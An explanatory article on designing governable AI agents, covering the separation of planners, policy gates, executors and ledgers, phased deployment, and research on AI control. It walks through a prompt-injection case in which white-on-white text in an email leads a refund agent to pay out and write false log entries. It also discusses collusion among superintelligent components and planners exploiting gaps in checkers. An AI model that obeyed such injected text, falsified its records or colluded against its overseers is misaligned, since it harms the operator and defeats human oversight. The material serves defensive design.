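# Building governable AI systems: separating capabilities, controls and oversight, and phasing deployment by risk

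## What makes an AI system governable

An AI system is governable when the people with authority over it can observe what it does, limit it, correct it and stop it, and can still do so after it becomes more capable. Governability is most pressing for AI agents, which are language models (the systems behind chatbots) with access to tools, because their output can change a database or move money. Engineers have two broad ways to keep an agent governable. They can separate its capabilities, permissions and oversight so that no single component handles all three, and they can deploy it in phases, starting each phase only when the evidence supports it.

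Governability overlaps with safety, but a system can have one and lack the other. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in the physical world, describes a robot that avoids unsafe actions by refusing many tasks, but gives people no timely chance to review its conduct and leaves no usable record of it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists design goals close to the four powers: people can inspect every decision afterwards, suspend or redirect the agent, recover from its failures, and change its policy without rewriting the agent. The list also reasonably requires the agent to complete useful tasks, since a system that does nothing is easy to govern.

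The powers to observe, limit, correct and stop an AI system belong to people, so software alone cannot supply them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system, epistemic access to it (knowing enough about what is going on), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Observing the system provides epistemic access, while limiting, correcting and stopping it are forms of causal power. Organisations often make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call an illusion of human control in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

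### A constructed example: the refund agent

In this fictional example, an online shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and issues refunds. It handles 2,000 cases a day, or one every 43 seconds around the clock. The average refund is $40, and shop policy caps each refund at $200.

Suppose the shop built this the quick way, with one language model that has access to the mail account, the order database and the payment credentials. The $200 cap is a line in the model's instructions, and the model keeps its own log of what it did and why.

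Then someone sends an email containing a fake policy in white type on a white background, under which any customer who quotes a certain phrase is due $200. This is prompt injection, which means putting text in material an AI system reads so that the system follows the writer's instructions. The model treats the text as real policy, pays, and logs "item arrived damaged, refund within limits". The sender then posts the phrase on a forum.

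A supervisor who reads the log sees only reports of damaged items. If 20 cases a day contain the phrase, the shop loses $4,000 a day, but the totals barely change. If every case that day ended in a refund, the average refund would rise from $40 to $41.60. Even if the model never exceeds the $200 cap, the shop could lose up to $400,000 a day across 2,000 customers. This attacker happened to stay within the cap, but another could ask for $2,000, and the model would then have to chobetween two conflicting pieces of text. Once the shop notices the problem, it can only correct the model by adding another sentence to the instructions, and it can't recover the money without knowing which log entries are false. It also can't stop the refunds without stopping replies to all 2,000 customers, because one model handles both, so a manager will hesitate to shut it down while the shop keeps losing money.

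All of this can happen without an attacker if a model confidently misreads the returns policy. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses "governability" more narrowly, to mean whether a model gives a warning signal before it errs on a given kind of task. It claims that no amount of guardrails or monitoring will catch errors that produce no signal. That is too strong for refunds, because a program that compares each refund with the order record will catch a payment on an order that does not exist, however confident the model was. The claim is more convincing where there is no such outside record to check.

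*Beyond Autonomy* (2026) calls the shop's predicament the governability gap, meaning that the system has no mechanism of its own to prevent, detect and recover from misbehaviour by the model. Adding a second model would not close the gap. Popular toolkits for combining several agents let a developer instruct one agent to review another's work, but that instruction exists only in the prompt. Nothing in the toolkits' architecture prevents the worker agent from skipping the review and calling a destructive tool directly.

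### How the powers weaken

A shop could start with all four powers and lose them without anyone deciding to give them up, because its AI system gained a more capable model, more permissions or more users.

Observation becomes harder as the number of cases grows. At two minutes a case, one person can read the 50 daily cases of a trial in under two hours, but 2,000 daily cases would take 67 hours. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that overseers also become less able to evaluate a system independently as its capabilities increasingly exceed theirs, and that the loss is worst where they must follow the system's reasoning instead of intervening from outside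 it. This argument draws on a framework from political theory, so it doesn't establish how quickly that ability declines. Still, it supports using limits that work even when nobody understands the model's reasoning.

Limits on an AI system weaken mainly through the permissions it is given. Each new tool adds a way to cause harm that somebody has to guard against, and some tools add many. IMDA gives the example of computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary computer and browser and can therefore take any action that a person at that computer could. A list of such an agent's tools is a poor guide to what it can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) recommends breaking a system down into its capabilities, such as executing code or altering permissions, and reserving the strictest controls for the riskiest ones.

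Correcting an AI system's mistake depends on being able to undo its action. A shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot take back a customer's address after emailing it to a stranger. With more users, a fault affects more accounts before anyone notices it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that traditional oversight tools such as rollbacks and emergency kill switches might not be effective for agents, which can work at superhuman speed and take irreversible actions.

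Stopping an agent can also fail because the shop has come to depend on it. After a year the shop may have let go the staff who used to answer the email, so nobody dares to use the switch even though it still works. The most extreme case is a system that can defeat its own constraints. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent agent that would nonetheless accept correction and shutdown, and finds a problem with each of three ways to get one. An agent that sincerely values its constraints presupposes a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI system the right values. Nobody has demonstrated an architecture that no intelligence could circumvent at that level of capability. And an agent too weak to escape would not be superintelligent. A refund agent is a far easier case, because the shop can keep the payment credentials somewhere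 the model cannot reach.

### Dividing the system

The principles for such a division are about fifty years old. In *On the role of scientific thought*, Edsger Dijkstra (1974) described "the separation of concerns" as studying one aspect of a subject in isolation while remembering that it is only one aspect. Parnas (1972) had already applied much the same idea to software in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Each module has its own responsibility and hides one design decision from the other modules, so programmers can change that decision without changing the rest. In the shop, engineers could replace the language model without changing the refund rules, and an auditor could study the rules without understanding the model.

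Two stricter rules come from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out least privilege, the rule that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. The paper also described separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Applied to decisions, this becomes separation of duties, which means that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action.

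Dividing an AI system's code into modules does not by itself limit what the running system can do. Parnas remarked that two systems with quite different divisions into modules could turn out identical once assembled into a running program. His modules help the people who write and change the software, but a program that holds a payment credential can use it however the source code is organized. A shop that splits its agent into a "planner" prompt and a "reviewer" prompt with shared credentials has therefore separated concerns but not privileges. Separation of duties starts with keeping credentials in separate components. For example, the language model, as planner, proposes a refund; a policy gate outside the model allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person; an executor, the only component with the payment credentials, pays approved refunds; and an audit ledger records each step where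 the planner cannot alter it.

### Control and oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and other texts call for control, often without defining either term. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a distinction between the two. Control is part of day-to-day operation and aims to prevent failures before or during the system's action. Oversight happens after the event or through policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them, or gives people reasons to prevent the next one. For example, a refund cap enforced by a program is control, while a supervisor who reviews last week's refunds and can order a lower cap is exercising oversight.

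A system can have control without human oversight. A car's automated fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but it works because engineers understand the system well enough to specify in advance every situation in which its limits must hold. Few agents that read free-form email will ever meet that standard. Oversight without control is also common. Liability, accident reports, appeals to a human reviewer and the correction of past decisions can all help, but none of them prevents the failure that triggers it. This is sometimes acceptable, as banks detect some fraud only after the event and still reverse the transaction in time. Manheim and Homewood rule out preventive oversight without control. For example, a person alerted to a burst of $200 refunds cannot stop them without a way to pause payments.

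They also suggest a crude measure of supervision, coverage × detection × remediation. If the shop's reviewers read 5% of cases, recognise half of the bad refunds among them, and recover 80% of the money on those, after-the-fact review recovers 2% of the loss (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02). Doubling the number of reviewers would raise that to 4%. The calculation assumes that reviewers pick cases at random, and a decent alarm would point them to the suspicious ones, but it shows why a shop with 2,000 cases a day cannot rely on reading them.

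The line between control and oversight is not perfectly sharp. Manheim and Homewood discuss an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe it either as a production system under oversight or as a single system with a human control inside it. Gaube and colleagues count intervention as part of oversight, including halting a single output in real time. The choice of term matters less than the two conditions both papers set, which are that somebody can recognise a failure and has the means to act on it. For example, a clerk who clicks "approve" on whatever the computer has decided meets neither condition.

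### Opening in phases

Even an agent whose capabilities, controls and oversight are separated will meet cases its designers did not foresee, so IMDA recommends gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring. A phase is a stage of deployment with fixed limits on users, permissions, volume and autonomy (how far the system may act without a person's approval, whatever it is technically able to do). These limits cap what the shop can lose while it learns how the agent behaves.

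For refunds, the cap on losses is the number of cases per day times the largest refund times the number of days it takes to notice a fault. At full volume, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days could cost 2,000 × $200 × 3, or $1.2 million. In an early phase of 100 cases a day with refunds up to $50, the same three days could cost $15,000. But with fewer cases, evidence accumulates more slowly, and a rare fault may not appear at all. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that oversight can be costly enough to undermine the point of having an autonomous agent. Phasing reduces this problem somewhat, because supervision is heaviest when there are the fewest cases.

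The $15,000 figure holds only if something other than the model enforces the two limits behind it, so phased deployment depends on that enforcement. If the $50 limit is only a sentence in the prompt and the model has the payment credentials, the exposure is whatever those credentials allow.

Boundaries also depend on phases, because a boundary is untested until someone attacks it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors which open unwanted paths of access go unnoticed in normal use, since normal use seldom includes attempts on those paths. A first month without incidents at the shop is thus weak evidence that the gate works. Staff have to send hostile emails, ask for $500 refunds and try to alter the ledger while a successful attack would cost only a few hundred dollars. How much a quiet month shows also depends on how the gate treats cases its rules don't list. If it pays only what the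 rules expressly permit, it tends to fail by refusing legitimate refunds, and customers complain. They don't complain about the improper payments that tend to get through a gate that blocks only what the rules forbid.

Tests also stop being valid when the system's use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose oversight relies on someone on board being able to take over when a sensor fails, which no longer works once the car is used to carry children. Every new phase of deployment brings a similar change in use. If the shop has tested its agent on emails from long-standing customers and then opens it to anyone with an order number, it has to attack the gate again.

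## Deciding which functions to separate

Engineers could divide an agent in many ways, and each division takes time and money, so they need a way to choose. One procedure is to list the functions the system performs, ask for each pair what harm could follow if a single component performed both, and separate the pairs where that harm is serious. Most agents have six functions: proposing an action, evaluating it, deciding whether to go ahead, executing it, recording it, and changing the rules.

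Six functions make 15 pairs, but a team can dismiss many quickly. A harm is serious if it is large, hard to reverse or hard to notice. Unnoticed harm is easy to underrate because a small daily loss can, over months, exceed a single large one. For the refund agent, six pairs deserve closer review.

| Functions in one component | What could happen at the shop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing and executing | Hidden text in an email leads straight to a payment | Separate: only the executor holds the payment credentials |
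| Proposing and evaluating | The model that believed a fake policy also judges whether the refund follows policy | Separate: the policy gate checks the order record |
| Proposing and recording | The model logs "item arrived damaged", and nobody can tell which entries are false | Separate: the planner cannot alter the ledger |
| Choosing and changing the rules | Someone who wants to approve a $2,000 refund raises the cap first | Separate: a new cap needs two other managers |
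| Evaluating and choosing | A faulty rule approves bad refunds until someone notices | Combine for small refunds; a person decides on large ones |
| Executing and recording | The executor pays without leaving an entry | Combine, but compare the ledger with the payment provider's statement |

The shop accepts two combinations of functions because something else limits the harm. The gate can both evaluate and choose for small refunds because people could not decide all 2,000 daily cases themselves. The executor can write its own entries because the payment provider keeps a second record, and a program can compare the two every night.

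This list of functions is sometimes too coarse. "Executing" covers both paying refunds and sending replies, but a manager needs to be able to stop each one separately, so the shop needs one executor for payments and another for email. It would gain nothing by separating the component that writes a greeting from the one that writes the rest of the reply.

Another approach is to draw boundaries by ownership. In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) extracted 77 items about agent systems from 11 research papers, industry guides and technical specifications, and sorted them into ten responsibilities. They separated two groups of capabilities wherever merging them would make it unclear who owns a decision, a piece of information or an effect on the outside world. This is a good way to find boundaries that a team has overlooked,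 but it is less useful for deciding which ones to build, because it gives unclear ownership of a prompt template the same weight as unclear ownership of a payment.

### People choosing among plans

The researcher Eric Drexler proposed the open agency model for large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. AI models generate several plans on request, other models criticise them, and people choose one. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in steps that each have a budget and a deadline, while people review the results and revise the plan. Drexler contrasts this with a unitary agent, a single system that both plans and acts to achieve its goals.

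The model's main safety benefit is that a plan has no effect until someone selects it. Planners also have to write their plans in a form that other components can act on, so people can read the plans and reject any that are poorly explained. Because the work proceeds in small steps, a bad choice need not be a disaster. Drexler thinks this would make ambitious tasks feasible with models that only usually do roughly what people want.

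Drexler's design separates roles, and a single very capable model could fill several of them with different prompts. That makes the design easy to implement, but separate prompts would not keep a model within its role if the roles shared credentials.

The open agency model is a proposal without proof or experimental support. It assumes that critics will expose bad plans and that people can judge the plans that reach them. One commenter questioned how much control people gain by choosing among plans. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what the chooser wants, since 2³² is about four billion, while a detailed plan contains thousands of bits. The commenter suggested giving feedback on successive pairs of plans instead, because each comparison adds another bit. This is a fair point about steering a plan towards what people want, but it matters less for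 preventing harm, because rejecting a plan takes only one bit.

### Planning against a model that people understand

David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed a more mathematical design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His goal is an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which AI poses an acute risk of catastrophe, without creating a worse risk itself. The design separates learning about the world, planning, and acting in real time. He cites MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, as evidence that such a separation need not make a system less capable.

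AI services first draft a formal model of the relevant part of the world. People review the draft much as programmers review code, and they discard whatever they can't understand. Other AI services help people express what they want, and what must not happen, in the language of that model. An AI planner then searches for policies (rules for how to act in each situation), and a verified program checks them against the requirements. AI can make the checker faster, but the design prevents AI from changing the checker's answer. Finally, a bargaining program selects a policy that balances the stakeholders' wishes, and the stakeholders decide whether to deploy it.

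Since any one model of the world could be wrong, the checker uses a whole set of them. A policy π passes only if, for every model M in the set,

P_M(π avoids the specified harm) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the largest probability of harm that people will accept. Suppose the shop believes that between 1% and 5% of refund requests are fraudulent. Paying all 2,000 requests automatically, at $40 each, would lose between $800 and $4,000 a day. If the shop will tolerate a loss of $2,000, a single guess of 2% fraud would let the plan through, but a check across the whole range rejects it. The hope is that if a planner tries to slip something harmful past the checker, at least one model in the set will reveal it.

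davidad states the assumptions openly. Scientists must be able to build world-models that are accurate enough for the task and that people fully understand. There must be some set of features, also understandable to people, that is enough to keep humanity safe. The checking must become feasible soon enough to be useful, and time limits must be able to stop the system from locking in its effects. He finds all four plausible and expects any failure to show up before deployment, so that the project would flop instead of causing a catastrophe. That is convincing for the checker, since engineers will know if it's too slow. It is less convincing for the world-model, because if a danger is missing from every model in the set, the proof will go through anyway.

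This design is also only a proposal. In March 2024, davidad marked the draft as largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, his programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA. He still considers the newer plan an open agency architecture.

### Enforcing rules outside the AI

A different design checks each of the AI's commands just before it takes effect, without changing how the AI plans. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) places a rule-enforcement module between an AI and the machine it controls, such as a car. The module passes commands that comply with the rules. If a command doesn't comply, the module substitutes a safe one, does nothing, or has the AI try again. The module contains no language model, and its rules have to be simple enough to write as yes-or-no conditions or decision trees, so engineers can test it exhaustively.

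The module runs on a tamper-resistant platform. When the computer starts, a security chip checks the digital signatures on the operating system and the module, and blocks any altered software from loading. The operating system gives only the module access to the steering and brakes. Changing the rules is a separate function. Experts such as traffic regulators write new rules and sign them with a key that never leaves a hardware device. The signing computers stay offline, and the system can require several people to sign.

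The paper's formal proof is narrower than its promise of provable safety suggests, because it assumes that the module's rules are good enough and proves only that the approved module is running them. Let m(c, r, s) be the command that reaches the machine when the AI issues command c, the module has loaded rules r, and the machine is in state s. The proof assumes that some set of rules q makes m(c, q, s) acceptable for every possible c and s. It then uses the properties of digital signatures to show that m is the approved module and that r = q, so the result is acceptable whatever the AI does.

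Wang and colleagues also assume that the AI and the machine it controls run on separate devices, and that the AI can't attack the hardware physically. The AI in their threat model has unlimited intelligence, but none of the nine attack paths they analyse involves persuading an authorised person to sign a bad rule. Requiring several signatures would make this kind of attack harder.

Such a module's usefulness to the shop would depend on the quality of its rules. If the only rule were the $200 cap, the white-text attack would pass because it stays within the cap. A rule that also required a matching order and a scanned return would stop most of those payments.

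The experiments are small. GPT-4o-mini, an outdated OpenAI model, had to find routes across grid maps. Without the module, it succeeded on 90% of 3×3 maps, 70% of 5×5 maps and 10% of 7×7 maps. With the module, it succeeded on all of them. But the module explained each illegal move to the model and let it try again, so the improvement reflects both enforcement and extra attempts. In other tests, the computer refused to load an altered module or altered rules, and blocked a rogue program from the controls. Those tests confirm that standard Linux protections work as configured, but none had a capable AI attack the platform.

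### One decision, several points of enforcement

Checking commands one at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to email outsiders, but not to do one after the other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore puts every decision in one place, the reasoning plane, which has access to the agent's plan, its earlier actions in the session, and the identity of whoever delegated authority to it. Four other planes enforce these decisions using security systems that companies already have.

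For a refund, the network plane would let the executor connect only to the payment provider. The identity plane would issue a short-lived credential for that one payment, the endpoint plane would check that the executor's machine is in an approved state, and the data plane would expose only that customer's order. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, escalate it to a person, defer it, change its details, narrow the agent's permissions, or roll back something already done.

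Authority shrinks each time someone passes it on. If the participants in a chain of delegation have permissions K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ, the agent at the end has only those that all of them share:

K* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

Suppose a manager can view orders and approve refunds, and the planner can view orders and draft emails. When the planner acts on the manager's behalf, it can only view orders. An attacker who takes over the planner doesn't gain the manager's power to approve refunds.

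By default, an action doesn't go ahead if an enforcement plane fails. However, Tallam lets low-stakes actions proceed before a slow plane has confirmed them, with a rollback if confirmation later fails. That would suit a recoverable refund but not an email containing a customer's address.

Tallam argues for the architecture's correctness properties but does not formally prove them. The tests used a working version of the decision engine but simulated the agent and the four enforcement planes. Nobody has yet tested the full architecture with a live agent. The engine computed the right permissions for all 5,000 random delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the delegator had. Each decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds. Another test deleted one entry at random from a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. Checking the log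 caught only 88.2% of the deletions, because no remaining entry refers to the newest one when it is deleted. Regularly certifying the newest entry raised detection to 100%, and the shop could do the same for its ledger.

The guarantee depends on the reasoning plane being trustworthy, since anyone who controls it controls every decision. Auditors could discover a takeover by rerunning past decisions against the recorded policy, but only if the reasoning plane can't rewrite the records. The agent software must also offer places to intervene. Tallam notes that all current software exposes an agent's tool calls, but little of it exposes the plan, where intervening would be most valuable.

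### Can a divided system be both capable and safe?

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic objection in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He was responding to an earlier proposal of Drexler's, in which advanced AI takes the form of many task-specific services instead of general-purpose agents. Soares expects this division to fail because either the services will lack the core of intelligence and be unable to do the tasks that matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, saw such services as potentially safer and easier to control, but worried about misuse.

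AI development has since made weak, narrow services a less likely outcome. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a forum comment, argues that Drexler's expectations were wrong on this point, since the copies of ChatGPT are identical and look more like one system than a society of different ones. The open agency model accommodates this by giving general models limited roles, but that approach still needs an explanation of why a general model in one of those roles would be safe.

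davidad accepts that his planner would be the component with "enough AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. His answer is that formal requirements point it at the right goal and the checker rejects any policy that fails them. He also accepts that his plan routes around the central problem, if that problem is to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He regards the architecture as a compromise for a world that may not have time to solve it.

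A participant in the thread replied that the central problem is less ambitious than that. The participant described it as building a system that gains whatever new understanding an impressive task requires without killing anyone, and placed the danger at the stage when the AI is learning the world-model. The participant also warned that proposals like this risk moving the part that produces large effects from one component to another without ever dealing with it. davidad answered that the learning stage would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the large effects would come from engineering, which the planner handles.

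That reply identifies the dangerous component, but safety still depends on the checker and the world-model. Another commenter pointed out that anything clever enough to find a suitable policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. A powerful search for policies that pass the check will tend to find ones that exploit gaps in it. The commenters don't resolve this, and they can't without an example of a world-model that has held up under such a search.

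The other line of defence concerns collusion. If the planner, the critics and the checkers are all highly intelligent, they might cooperate against the people they serve. One commenter in the thread replied that Drexler's argument never required limits on intelligence, only conditions under which collusion is fragile, and that those conditions are natural to create. In a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler writes that several copies of one system aren't enough. He looks for diverse systems that compete and have different roles and adversarial relationships. davidad finds the argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but he expects the probability of collusion in an unconstrained debate between two systems to approach 1 as they become superintelligent.

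A critic of the collusion argument granted that in some possible set of 20 superintelligences, one would defect against the others, but said that getting anything constructive out of them was a separate problem. Nobody has shown how to build the right set, or how to tell whether a given set is the right one. Soares's objection therefore still applies to using a divided system to control something much more intelligent than its overseers.

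It applies much less to the refund agent. The shop doesn't need a brilliant planner, and even a brilliant one wouldn't have the payment credentials. The planner's remaining influence would come mostly through text, because it writes to customers and explains its proposals to the clerk who reviews large refunds. A gate can check the order record without using the planner's explanation, but a persuasive explanation might sway the clerk.

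### What separation costs

Yu and colleagues built an agent that answers questions about investment portfolios and submits trades. In one test, a portfolio manager with shares in four semiconductor companies asked about the portfolio's carbon intensity (emissions relative to revenue) and which holdings drove it. To answer, the agent's components sent each other 27 messages, counting both requests and replies. Across seven questions, the number of messages ranged from 5, for a question about share prices that the agent declined to answer, to 41, for a comparison between two years.

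Fourteen of the 27 exchanges were requests to the system's knowledge store and calculation services, or replies to those requests. Any agent using those services would need them, so separation did not cause them. The researchers didn't build an undivided version for comparison, so the total measures the length of the path, not how much separation added to it.

Even so, a long path has more places to fail. If each of 27 exchanges works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all 27 succeed about 97.3% of the time (0.999²⁷). With 2,000 cases a day, about 53 would stall. Retrying fixes most of these failures, but if the executor pays a refund and its confirmation gets lost, a retry could pay the customer twice. Each refund therefore needs a unique number that the payment provider will accept only once.

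Delay matters more for some systems than others. An extra 50 milliseconds per exchange would add 1.35 seconds to a chain of 27 exchanges. No customer waiting for an email would notice that, but it is too long a delay when a car needs to brake. Tallam's timings suggest that evaluating the rules is a negligible part of the delay, and that looking up and classifying data is likely to take longer.

If every action must pass through one gate, a failure of that gate stops them all. When the shop's gate fails, about 83 cases an hour join the queue. The shop can tolerate that for a morning, but a hospital might need a fallback that keeps a few essential actions available.

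Separating functions has drawbacks besides slowing the system down. Every component that receives or logs a customer's address is another place it could leak from, and Yu and colleagues caution that separation doesn't provide confidentiality by itself. The shop also has to write down rules that its staff may know only from habit, such as when to refund a loyal customer without a receipt. Tallam thinks companies systematically underestimate this work.

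### When separate credentials or machines are necessary

Separation can be logical or physical. Logically separated components have distinct jobs and interfaces but may share a program, a machine or a password. Physically separated components have their own credentials and often their own machines. Yu and colleagues note that a logical boundary becomes an enforceable security boundary only when the two sides also have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains (a fault on one side doesn't bring down the other).

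They recommend physical separation where components need different credentials, deserve different levels of trust, have to grow independently, or change at different rates. Otherwise, components can share a machine as long as it is clear which one is responsible for each decision and where the system enforces it. At the shop, the code that chooses a reply template and the code that fills it in can share a machine, because the aim of separating them is to make the software easier to change and neither can do much damage.

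Components need separate credentials when one could be fooled or taken over and another can cause serious harm. The planner reads emails from strangers and the executor moves money, so the planner must not be able to read the payment credentials, even from the executor's memory. Separate machines are safer when an attacker might break through a shared operating system, or when one component has to keep working after another fails. For example, the shop's ledger and its switch for stopping payments must keep working if the planner fails. Governable AI requires separate devices for the AI and the machine it controls because its threat model includes an AI that attacks the software around it.

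Moving components onto separate machines doesn't always help. If the shop puts its gate and its executor on different machines but the executor pays whatever the gate approves, an attacker who controls the gate can still empty the account. The executor needs its own limit, such as a daily maximum that the payment provider enforces.

Engineers can test whether a boundary is enforceable by trying to cross it. Yu and colleagues submitted a trade that broke the fund's rules, and the system held it for approval. It rejected approval from a portfolio manager and from the person who had submitted the trade, even though that person was allowed to approve other people's trades. It accepted approval from a separate compliance officer. The researchers designed the system around these boundaries, so the result shows that software can enforce them, but not that they are the best ones to draw. The shop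 can run a similar test by giving an engineer everything the planner has, including its credentials and network access, and asking them to issue a refund without going through the gate. If they succeed, the system isn't enforcing the separation between planner and executor.

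## Putting the permission check outside the model

The planner can't pay a refund on its own as long as the components that approve and pay refunds run outside the language model and keep working when something goes wrong. Jing (2026) built and evaluated a system of this kind in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. Jing's agent runs commands on a Windows computer instead of paying refunds, but the system has the same parts: a planner, a policy gate, an executor, and a ledger that an independent auditor reviews on a schedule.

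### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The planner reads the email, finds the order, and sends the gate a typed request, which is a form with fixed fields for the operation ("refund"), order number, amount and reason code. The operation field accepts only values from a short list, and the amount field accepts only a number. Hidden text in the email might change what the planner enters, but it can't add a new kind of action or pass a persuasive argument to the gate. Jing's system uses typed requests because people can write the same command in many ways, and a gate that checks the text of commands will miss some versions.

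The gate then fetches the order record itself and checks that the customer bought the lamp, that the shop hasn't already refunded it, that the amount doesn't exceed the price, and that the returns desk has scanned the lamp back in. The planner's reason code doesn't count as evidence. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle in a system that turns written policies into rules for a gate. That gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the manager has approved this" has no effect.

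The gate can allow the refund, refuse it, or send it to a person to decide. Jing's system refuses the refund if nobody responds in time.

If the gate allows the refund, it issues an approval that covers only this exact request. It computes a digest of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and stores it with the approval. The executor recomputes the digest just before paying. If someone has changed $40 to $140 since the approval, the digests differ and the executor doesn't pay.

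Each approval also works only once. The executor itself records that it has used the approval, because if a separate clean-up step did this and failed, the approval would remain valid. In NOMOS, a failed attempt uses up the approval too, so the agent needs a new one to try again. At the shop, the new approval should carry the same refund number as the old one, so that the payment provider still won't pay twice.

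Finally, Jing's system records the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case as separate entries in the ledger. If there is a decision to pay but no receipt, the auditor knows that something went wrong in between. The planner can't write to the ledger, the gate or the rules file, so it can't cover up a bad refund or loosen the rules that would have stopped it.

### When a part fails

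A gate that can't read its rules or the order record has to refuse the request, or an attacker could get a refund by breaking the gate. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends this to the ledger by blocking any action the system can't record. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) likewise blocks the agent's actions whenever the policy engine hits an error, and accepts that the agent will sometimes be unavailable.

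Whether a gate refuses by default also depends on how people word its rules. The rule "Pay only if the returns desk has scanned the item" blocks the refund when the scanning system is down. The rule "Don't pay if the fraud service has flagged the customer" lets the refund through when the fraud service is down, because there is no flag. Yu, Kim and Choi therefore prefer preconditions to prohibitions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

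A system designed to refuse by default may not do so when part of it breaks. Jing deliberately broke parts of the system in 32 tests, for example by removing the rules or making the ledger unwritable, and the system failed safely in 87.5% of the tests.

### Instructions compared with enforcement

Telling the model to ask before doing anything dangerous is much simpler than checking permissions outside it, but this was unreliable in Jing's test. Jing gave the instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then had each model rule on 150 operations five times. Of the 2,250 calls, 2,164 produced a readable decision. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 decisions) and 94.7% of the operations that Jing had disguised to get past a check.

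In those figures, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission. This is reasonable for an agent working alone, which might grant its own request, but an attentive person would have stopped some of these operations. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation, yet it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its answers across all cases, including harmless ones. The models' inconsistency is harder to attribute to this counting method. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

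Instructions greatly reduce policy violations but don't eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent that hadn't seen the policy broke it in over 98% of the episodes that contained a threat. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt broke it in 13% to 15% of them. At 13%, someone who sent the shop 20 hostile emails could expect two or three payments, and could then send more.

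Yu, Kim and Choi compared the two approaches more directly, using simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the airline agent's calls that changed something broke the policy, as did 30.8% of the retail agent's. With a gate, the rates fell to 2.6% and 6.9%. The agents ran on a fairly small open model, and a looser reading of when a customer has to confirm a change lowers the airline's prompt-only rate to 36.8%. Airline agents also completed more tasks with the gate, perhaps because each refusal included the text of the rule, so the agent could try something else.

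However, a gate isn't automatically better than a prompt, because its protection depends on what it checks. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) took 33 attack variants that would work on an unprotected agent and counted how many each of four gates would admit. A gate that checked only which tool the agent wanted to use admitted 27. Simple checks on the details of the request reduced that to 18, and more careful ones to 6. A gate that limited the agent to what its current task required admitted 1. For the shop, the weakest gate would check only whether the agent may issue refunds at all, while the strongest would check whether it may refund this order, for this amount, to the card used to pay for it.

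The same study shows that prompts can have unpredictable effects. A warning in the prompt barely changed how often a small model followed planted instructions (67% to 65%) but cut a larger model's rate from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector lowered the rates to 12% and 0%, though only against attacks that didn't adapt to the defence.

### What Jing's experiment measured

Jing's main experiment used 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 plainly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and the 32 deliberate faults. Jing fixed the cases before testing any version of the system and ran them on eight variants. Attack success covers only 117 of the disguised operations because the other five could never have run.

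| Variant | Attack success | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution with no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Typed requests only | 22.2% (18 attacks) | 0% |
| Planner, gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a check of the file just before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox (as deployed) | 7.7% | 11.1% |

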